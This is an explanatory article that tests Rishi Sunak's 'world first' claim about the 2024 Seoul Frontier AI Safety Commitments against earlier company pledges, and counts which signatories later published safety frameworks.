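# Rishi Sunak's "world first" claim about the Seoul AI safety commitments

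## What Sunak said and what the companies signed

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Seoul commitments are voluntary and concern the severe risks that the most capable AI models might pose, such as help with building weapons. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, called it "a world first to have so many leading AI companies", and "from so many different parts of the globe", agree to the same commitments on AI safety. His statement is in the UK government's press release from that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

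Sunak's "world first" claim was that many leading AI companies from many regions had agreed to one text. He did not say that no AI company had made a safety pledge before, which would have contradicted the same release. In it, the government described the commitments as building on agreements from an earlier summit at Bletchley Park, the US Voluntary Commitments and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Someone refuting Sunak's claim would need to find an earlier text of comparable breadth, and a pledge by a handful of American firms would not be enough.

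Most readers saw a shorter version of Sunak's claim. The government was the first to shorten it, using the words "Historic first" in its headline. A day later, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) still listed the regions but reduced the rest to "a world first". A photo caption in the Jersey Evening Post had Sunak calling "the development" a world first. Silicon Republic's *Global AI leaders agree to safety rules at Seoul summit* (2024) applied the phrase to the summit in its opening line, although it gave the fuller wording lower down. A week later, Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) applied it to the document. Brown (2024) was furthest from the original, writing of an "unprecedented move" in *Google, OpenAI, and Microsoft promise to never destroy humanity*.

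The short form of Sunak's claim is easy to rebut, but the rebuttal doesn't apply to his actual sentence. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had already accepted non-binding safeguards at the White House in 2023, as the Associated Press noted in passing in a report that SecurityWeek ran as *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*.

Sunak also claimed that the commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability from the leading companies about how they plan to build AI safely, and that the agreement "sets a precedent for global standards on AI safety". The claim of novelty could be checked the same day against a list of earlier pledges, but these two claims need different tests. The word "ensure" presents a prediction about the companies' transparency and accountability as a guarantee. The government was more careful at the top of the release, where it wrote that the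 agreement "commits companies to ensuring" such things, which makes the companies responsible for delivering them.

Whether the text set a precedent depends on how others used it afterwards. A government spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* argued that the commitments set one because the companies came from the US, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China. But one claim can be true without the others. A text can have the broadest range of signatories of its kind and still ensure nothing, and a legislature can use a text as a first draft even if companies ignore it.

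### The summits and the sixteen companies

The Seoul summit was the second of its kind. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) also called that declaration a "world-first agreement". South Korea agreed at Bletchley to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next one in person. In Seoul, Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired a session of leaders by video, and ministers met the following day. The French summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that this summit was the deadline for each company to publish a safety framework, a document on how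 it will assess and manage severe risks from its frontier AI.

So the companies had a little under nine months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a head start, because the commitments drew on frameworks they had already adopted (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

According to the list in *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024), nine of the original sixteen companies have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French, and Zhipu AI (which signed as Zhipu.ai and is now called Z.ai) is Chinese. Sunak's phrase "so many different parts of the globe" therefore depends on seven companies from five countries.

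Four more companies joined after Sunak made his claim in May 2024, so the claim has to be judged without them. The UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### The text

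The commitments are a page or two long. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. The only duty with a date is in the preamble, which commits companies to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the French summit. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which a footnote defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a company whose best model has fallen well behind could argue that it has no frontier AI and therefore nothing to assess.

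In the preamble the companies also affirm eight current "best practices", with no deadline:

- red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find its faults;
- work toward sharing information;
- spending on cybersecurity and on safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- rewards for outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
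- tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- public reports on what a model can do, what it can't, and where its use is appropriate;
- research on societal risks;
- the use of frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges.

The eight numbered paragraphs that follow fall under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V are on managing risk, VI is on accountability, and VII and VIII are on transparency.

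| Paragraph | What the company undertakes | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and which outside evaluations to consider |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them with examples, and monitor how close a model comes | Where the thresholds lie, and how far its home government has a say |
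| III | Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this, and take account of new science and standards | How much to invest |
| VI | Keep to paragraphs I–V through internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient |
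| VII | Be publicly transparent about paragraphs I–VI, and share further detail with "trusted actors" | What is too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence | Whether outsiders take part at all |

### Thresholds and the promise to halt

Paragraph II defines a threshold as the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated it.

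Suppose a company writes in its framework that a model crosses the threshold once it can guide a person without scientific training through making a chemical weapon. The company trains a new model and tests it partway through. The answers are patchy but improving, so the company tests more often. By the end of training the answers are complete, and the model has crossed the threshold.

That alone does not halt the model's development or release. The company now trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and tightens security around the weights so that nobody can steal them and run the model without the filter. Then it hires testers to break these defences. If the testers fail, the company may judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. If they keep getting through and the company finds no remedy, it has promised not to release the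 model. If merely possessing the model is too dangerous, say because the company cannot protect the weights from theft, it has promised to stop developing it as well. This last resort is the promise to halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for arrangements like this, in which a model reaching a predefined capability triggers a specific response.

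Paragraphs II and IV use thresholds differently. In paragraph II, a threshold marks a danger that calls for safeguards, while under paragraph IV the company has to keep the risk that remains after safeguards "below the thresholds". A footnote allows companies to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. If a company chooses capabilities, as the one in the example did, filtering the model's answers does not bring it back below the threshold, because the model still has the capability. The company then needs a second standard for how good the safeguards have to be, which the Seoul text does not provide.

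Several news outlets described the companies' promise to halt development as a "kill switch". In *Tech giants pledge AI safety commitments*, Browne (2024) reported for CNBC that companies would "implement" one, and Newsio (2024) reposted the story. The Associated Press reported that companies would "have to hit the kill switch" in extreme cases, and Das (2024), in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit*, described them as adding a kill switch to AI. The most careful of these reports was Sloan's (2024) *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, which explained below the headline that the "so-called kill switch" was a policy of halting development.

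The commitments contain no kill switch, which would turn off a model that is already running. Paragraph IV is about managers' decisions on whether to keep building a model or to release it. No paragraph requires a company to build in a means of shutting a model down, to withdraw one already in use, or to give anyone outside the company the power to order either. A company could write withdrawal into its own procedures, in the spirit of paragraph IV, but that would not help much where the weights are already public, because the company could not shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Two of the original sixteen companies stressed their open models in the press release that announced the commitments. Meta pointed to Llama 3, and the Technology Innovation Institute said it was "committed to open source" its language models.

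### What the text leaves to the companies

The commitments are "voluntary", according to their opening sentence, and later terms give companies more leeway. Companies set their own thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Their approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve in the future" if they publish the change and their reasons. On a plain reading, this includes the promise to halt in paragraph IV, so a company could weaken that promise, explain why in public, and still say that it had kept to the text.

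The accountability in paragraph VI is internal: a company assigns roles, provides resources and reviews its own governance. The text does not provide for an inspector, penalties or a complaints procedure. If a company withholds something from the public as commercially sensitive, it should still share the detail with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints. None of the sixteen companies has its headquarters in Britain, unless one counts Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that the government listed beside its parent. For almost all of them, therefore, the British government was not the home government and depended on the companies regarding it as a trusted actor.

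Critics attacked these gaps immediately. Some of the criticism was imprecise. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop complained of "empty promises" and of vague principles such as "ethical", a word that does not appear in the commitments. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a stronger criticism. In remarks to the Guardian that Jackson quotes, she objected to companies deciding what is dangerous and then choosing what to do about it, and called for institutions that set the limits on behalf of the people affected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the accountability of frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing", partly because companies revise them unilaterally. That rating covers the White House pledges and the companies' own policies as well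 as the Seoul text.

The defence of the commitments is that publication can partly substitute for enforcement. Once a company publishes its thresholds, outsiders can compare them with its rivals' and with its own conduct, and under the footnote on thresholds it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached one. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough". Leaving room for revision also makes some sense while the science of testing models is young. Even supporters, though, treated the text as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it but said in the same press release that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

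The UK government was in no rush to make such commitments mandatory. In a Financial Times interview copied by gamestartup (2024), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that a law begun the year before would probably have been out of date by the time it arrived, and that the voluntary agreements made at Bletchley had been working. A few weeks earlier, Politico had reported that three of the four developers who agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

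## Whether it was a world first

The case for Sunak's claim rests on the seven signatories from outside the United States. The UK government's press release highlighted two of them, China's Zhipu AI and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, by naming them before the full list. With Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer had signed the same safety text as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

The shared text also went beyond general principles, because it included the promise to halt. Such a promise is more useful when rivals make it too, because a developer that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on, and may expect one of them to build the dangerous model anyway. If only American firms had made the promise, competition from China would always put pressure on them to break it. This is the best reason to care whether Sunak was right about the "different parts of the globe".

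Several respected outsiders backed the commitments on the day. Yoshua Bengio especially praised the promise to halt and called the text an "important step forward in establishing an international governance regime". Ben Garfinkel called it "crucial and historic" and expected it to speed up the creation of shared standards. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety, said the commitments "hold frontier AI developers accountable" for the risks of their most powerful systems.

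All three made their statements in the government's own press release. It carried 22 statements from people outside the two host governments, 13 of whom worked for or advised a signatory. Such a release was never going to include a sceptic, so the praise is weak evidence of novelty, and some of it is evidence against it. Tse described the text as building on the Bletchley Declaration, and David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, called it in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort".

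### What the companies had already promised

Nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Seven companies accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as July signatories, and Cohere and IBM as September signatories. xAI was the only American company in Seoul that had not signed the White House commitments.

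The eight "best practices" in the Seoul preamble are the White House's eight items, in the same order and largely in the same words, and most of the changes are cuts.

| Item | White House, July 2023 | Change in Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Covers misuse, societal risks and national security | Covers "severe and novel threats" |
| Sharing information | Among companies and governments, on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Names neither the parties nor the subjects |
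| Protecting unreleased weights | Spending on cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards | None |
| Outside reports of flaws | Incentives to find and report them | None |
| AI-generated media | Provenance data, watermarks or both | Drops the named techniques |
| Public reports on models | Include effects on fairness and bias | Drops fairness and bias |
| Research on societal risks | Includes bias, discrimination and privacy | Drops the examples |
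| Great challenges | "Society's" | "The world's" |

The White House text also explains what each promise involves. For model weights, it requires companies to limit access to staff whose jobs need it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. The Seoul text has no such detail. On these eight points, nine companies therefore promised somewhat less in Seoul than they had already promised in Washington. Repeating the promises was more useful for the other seven companies, which had not signed the earlier list.

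The earlier signatories also had not shown that they kept these promises. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies (the fifteen from 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024) on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores measure public evidence and may understate actual security, since a company may have good reasons to say little about how it protects its weights. The Seoul text repeated the promise to secure model weights almost word for word and added no way of checking it.

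### Thresholds before Seoul

The White House text contains no thresholds and no promise to halt, and researchers noticed the gap within three months. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compared the July commitments with established risk management methods. They found room for better internal governance, for monitoring and incident response after release, and for a pre-release review that depends on the results of risk assessment. Paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul text include a version of that review and paragraph VI covers governance, but the text doesn't cover incident response.

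So the thresholds were new to a joint pledge, but the idea already existed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the Bletchley summit and seven months before Seoul, describes them as part of what it calls responsible capability scaling. Under this approach, a company assesses a model's risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are not in place.

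In places this paper is stricter than the Seoul text. It recommends thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information" would agree on whether a model had reached one. It suggests setting lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company acts before a model reaches the dangerous level. It also suggests that companies inform the relevant government when a model meets a threshold, which the Seoul text does not require. But the paper only listed options for companies to choose from. The government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and no company signed the paper. In Seoul, sixteen companies signed commitments based on the first option.

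Companies had also written safety policies for Bletchley, at the request of the technology secretary. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and a UK government list for the summit also included Inflection AI. All of them later agreed to the Seoul text, with Google signing for DeepMind. The policies were separate documents rather than a common pledge, but outsiders could compare them. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, fifteen researchers scored the companies from 0 to 2 on each of 42 practices in the government's paper. The Seoul approach, in which companies publish policies and outsiders judge them, had therefore already been tried.

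Three developers had full safety frameworks before the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and dates the first such framework, Anthropic's, to September 2023. OpenAI adopted one later that year, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. METR found thresholds and conditions for halting in all three. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in the government's press release that she was "excited to see many parties agreeing to set out such red lines". That is a fair account of what Seoul added, since thirteen more companies agreed to set red lines like those that already existed.

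The government also acknowledged the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct as a forerunner of the Seoul text. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) summarised the code as a voluntary list of actions that the G7 "suggests" organisations follow at every stage of an AI system's life. Governments agreed on the code and recommended it to companies, but it had no company signatories in 2023, so it cannot be an earlier case of companies "all agreeing to the same commitments".

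### Pledges that had already crossed borders

Two of the fifteen companies on the White House's 2023 list were foreign, Cohere from Canada and Stability AI from Britain. The Biden administration had also consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, including those of Canada, France, South Korea and the UAE. Of the original Seoul signatories' home countries, only China appears in neither the list of companies nor the list of governments consulted.

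The 2023 Bletchley summit involved a slightly wider group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out what political leaders and a group of companies, including xAI and France's Mistral AI, agreed there on testing the next generation of models. Its language is soft, since the participants mainly "recognised the importance" of working together. NDTV's *At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks* reported that a Chinese vice minister signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, but that China was absent on the second and did not join the agreement on testing.

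Together, the White House list and the Bletchley statement cover eleven of the original sixteen. The five that Seoul added are G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, all from Asia if one counts the Gulf.

A Chinese company had nevertheless signed an international pledge on AI three months earlier. In February 2024, at a forum in Slovenia, eight organisations agreed with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, to apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. UN News' *World News in Brief* lists Lenovo from China, LG AI Research from South Korea, Telefonica from Spain, and Microsoft among them. The agreement's safety provisions call for testing before an AI system reaches the market and risk assessments afterwards. UNESCO also claimed a first, saying that companies had never before engaged with the United Nations in this area.

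The UNESCO agreement shows that Seoul was not the first time Chinese and Western companies had accepted a common text on AI. It is weaker evidence against Sunak's claim, which was about "leading AI companies". The UNESCO signatories included Lenovo, which is best known for computers, and Mastercard. Microsoft is the only company that signed both the UNESCO agreement and the Seoul commitments.

The closest precedent for the Seoul text was an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections, which technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists twenty signatories, four more than the Seoul text had. Eight of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, later signed the Seoul text. The twenty also included two British companies, Arm and Stability AI, a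 Japanese company, Trend Micro, and TikTok, which had a Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The Munich Security Conference's later list, *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, has 27 names, with LG AI Research among the additions.

The accord had more signatories than the Seoul commitments, including many leading developers and a Chinese-owned company, but it is much narrower. It covers faked audio, video and images of candidates and officials, and false information about how to vote (Munich Security Conference, 2024). Companies agreed to assess their models only for that risk. Its commitments also apply only where they are relevant to a company's services, so Arm, which designs chips, and TikTok could sign the same text and take on quite different duties. The Seoul text gives each company a lot of discretion, but the same eight paragraphs apply to all of them.

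### The missing Chinese companies

The government said that the sixteen signatories "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This was roughly true for the United States, although Nvidia was missing and Inflection AI had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before. It was not true for China, where Alibaba and Tencent did not sign. Both had their own models and were far larger than Zhipu AI, which did sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu AI ranked third in China among suppliers of language models to businesses.

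Singer reports that the organisers approached other Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how important China was to the commitments. They evidently did not think that Zhipu AI alone could represent the Chinese industry. Singer calls the absence of the other companies "a substantial limitation", but warns against attributing it to lack of interest.

DeepSeek was little known outside China in May 2024, so it would be unfair to blame the British government for failing to recruit it. By January 2025, however, DeepSeek had released one of the world's best open models, and Singer judged Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to be only slightly behind the leaders. The list had few Chinese companies when Sunak praised it, and it became less representative within months as Chinese models improved.

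In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, released the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The seventeen signatories included many of the companies missing from the Seoul list, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer counts sixteen of the signatories, all but Zhipu AI, as new to such promises. He thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because many of the undertakings are similar and some use identical language. Both cover red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, research on risks, and the use of AI on global problems. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

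The Chinese text lacks Seoul's emphasis on red lines. Singer regards thresholds, and the steps a company takes on reaching them, as the core of the Seoul text, and suggests that China may have found them too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to lift the economy. Most of what the Chinese text shares with Seoul is therefore the older, easier commitments that Seoul had taken from the White House.

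The December pledge came too late to affect whether the Seoul commitments, made in May, were a world first. It does show that many Chinese companies were ready to promise something if the text was Chinese and perhaps milder. Singer saw a familiar pattern, in which China launches a domestic version of an international project before joining the original. China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

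He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text by the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three out of twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not list DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent among the signatories.

Even the domestic consensus may have been looser than it seemed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that a slightly expanded version appeared in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 without DeepSeek among its backers. A reader objected in a comment below the article that this second text was only a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first.

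### The verdict on each reading

If "world first" means the first AI safety pledge by companies, the claim is false. The White House commitments came ten months earlier, and more than half of the Seoul signatories had accepted them.

The claim is also false if it means the first international pledge. The White House list already included a Canadian and a British company. Even if that is too few to make a pledge international, the UNESCO agreement had signatories from China, South Korea, Spain and the United States, and it called for safety testing.

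Sunak's actual sentence is true. No earlier text had brought so many leading developers, from so many regions, under the same general commitments on AI safety, and none had combined such a range of signatories with thresholds and a promise to halt. The Munich accord had no signatory from the Gulf and covered only one kind of misuse, though someone who counts TikTok as Chinese and faked election videos as a matter of AI safety could argue that it came first. Sunak's claim holds by a modest margin, because it depends on five Asian signatories. The other eleven had all appeared on the Washington or Bletchley lists. For China, the claim depends on Zhipu AI, which missed the Paris deadline for publishing its framework.

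## Whether the companies published what they promised

Sunak said that the commitments "ensure" transparency from the leading AI companies. The easiest promise to test is the only one with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen companies published one around that time, counting a draft from xAI. The other six still had not done so by December 2025.

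The commitments did not ensure even that every company wrote a safety framework, but many more companies had one afterwards. Three already had one before Seoul, and seven of the other thirteen wrote one later.

### The count at the deadline

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, made an early count in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The tracker recorded whether each of the original sixteen companies had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, and it graded their policies, mainly on their written content. In a press release of 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed on at least one component. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

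*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the tracker's results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. The six that fell short are probably the six with no safety framework, since the groups are the same size. The ten companies that did not fully meet the commitments are therefore a different group from the ten that published, although the two overlap. Meta and xAI, for example, had published something, but the tracker rated it incomplete.

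By writing "fully met", the ITU made the best six companies sound better than the tracker did. The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Its grades are the opinion of a group that campaigns for more responsible AI development, so they are weaker evidence than the fact that a company did or did not publish. The group's executive director, Tyler Johnston, still called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and wanted the companies to follow through.

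### Ten of sixteen, not twelve

The best-known count comes from METR, which keeps an index of safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Ten of them were among the sixteen companies announced in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four that joined later, so the total is twelve of twenty. The figure "12 of 16" has circulated but is wrong, because it counts Magic and Nvidia among the original sixteen.

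| Record in December 2025 | Original sixteen | Later four |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Published nothing of the kind | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The same twelve companies were already on METR's March 2025 list. Some of them revised their frameworks over the next nine months, but no other company joined the list. The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to publish, but after it passed, nothing in the commitments put pressure on the rest.

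IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing practices for governing AI, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on products such as phones. Neither document is the framework "focused on severe risks" that the companies had promised, though counting both would be another way to reach twelve of sixteen.

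A stricter reader could also take companies off the list. METR notes that Cohere's framework does not focus solely on catastrophic risk. It covers malware and child sexual exploitation, but also discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework or in Naver's, which leaves eight of the original sixteen companies with such thresholds. Cohere and Naver may still have kept the promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways. Even when a framework clearly qualifies, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company has followed it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the commitments in the twelve frameworks too vague to show whether companies had kept them.

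Seven of the nine American companies that signed in May 2024 published a framework, compared with three of the seven from elsewhere. The commitments were most novel in their geographical range, but of the five Asian companies that made Sunak's "world first" claim true, only G42 and Naver published a framework.

The December list is also METR's last full count. Its newer page, *Published company policies*, collects the frameworks and their successive versions but does not list the signatories that have yet to publish one. That makes it harder for the public to notice a company that never published.

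### xAI's draft

xAI met the deadline only in form. The draft that xAI (2025) dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, was for "future models not currently in development". It therefore did not apply to the versions of its Grok model that people were already using, or to any that the company was then building. xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months.

xAI missed its own 10 May deadline for publishing the final version of its safety policy, as the Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. A TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* gave the same account. Both reports say that xAI released the draft at the Seoul summit in February, but the February summit was in Paris.

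xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, dropped the draft label. It applies to "AI models such as Grok" and no longer excludes current models. This made xAI more than six months late for the Seoul deadline and more than three months late for its own.

The company has kept publishing since then. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, one day before a Californian law requiring large developers to publish such documents took effect. xAI (2026) published a newer version on 30 June 2026. As of late 2026, xAI is among the companies that have published, but its case is poor evidence that a voluntary deadline was enough.

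### The Chinese signatories

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. It adds that the problem is not specific to China, because eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one. That is fair, since the other five are from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The paper's total is based on METR's list, so it does not independently confirm METR's count.

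MiniMax and 01.AI had some excuse for missing the deadline, as they joined the government's list only days before it. That excuse was weaker by December, when they still had nothing on METR's list. Nvidia and Magic joined in the same update, and both had frameworks by March.

The record on Zhipu AI is more confusing, because the company changed its account. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, regularly surveys AI companies and grades them on safety. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from July, Zhipu AI described its safety framework as "Published & Implementation in progress". But in the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute's reviewers gave Zhipu AI an F for safety frameworks, the same grade as DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments.

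That November, the institute's own records on Zhipu AI were inconsistent. Its sheet *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described the company's framework as published, in almost the same words as the company's survey answer. But *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the sheet that reviewers used to grade companies' safeguards, named frameworks from five companies and none from Zhipu AI. A month later, METR had no framework from the company.

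When the Future of Life Institute repeated the question in 2026, the company, by then called Z.ai, chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, therefore lists Z.ai as a signatory without a published framework.

The 2025 answer may have been a mistake, or it may have referred to an internal document. In the same survey, Zhipu AI said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk, which suggests it had some procedures. But an internal document would not fulfil the promise, because outsiders could not check the company's conduct against it. Since a company's own answer can be this unclear, anyone who counts a framework as published should be able to point to the document.

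Z.ai's later conduct was better than its paperwork when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model was much better at hacking than its predecessor, scoring 54.4%, up from 24.4%, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai offered the model through its own services but planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

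This is close to what a safety framework should describe: a company sees a dangerous capability, then tests further before an irreversible release. But Z.ai had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not know what test result, if any, would have led it to keep the weights private. This mattered in practice because the safety non-profit SaferAI had tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

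### Mistral and open weights

The 2026 index covers seven of the twenty signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Z.ai and Mistral had not. The Future of Life Institute also tracks how far companies have implemented their frameworks, though for this it relies heavily on what the companies report. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, while the institute's sheet on the Seoul commitments still described the work as in progress.

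Mistral did not answer the survey. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also calls for a safety framework, so Mistral may have one that it has not published. It ranked last of nine companies in the overall index.

Mistral responded that the index penalises open-source efforts. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that businesses using its open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that there is a risk in itself in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that "open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power".

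This argument has some merit. Outsiders can usually study only what the developer of a closed model lets them reach, but they can test an open model itself, alter it and publish what they find. No framework makes that possible. If transparency meant only access to the finished product, Mistral would do better than several companies that published frameworks.

But Sunak's claim was about transparency over how companies plan to build AI safely, and nobody can learn from a model's weights which risks Mistral would consider intolerable, or what it would do if its next model posed them. A plan also matters more for open models, because a company cannot undo their release. A company that releases open models can still publish a framework. Meta, then known for its open Llama models, did so in time for the Paris summit.

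### Companies without frontier models

Some of the missing companies could also be excused entirely, because the commitments cover only frontier AI and they may not have any. This is plausible for Inflection AI, which had lost most of its staff before the summit, and for Samsung if it works mainly on models small enough for a phone.

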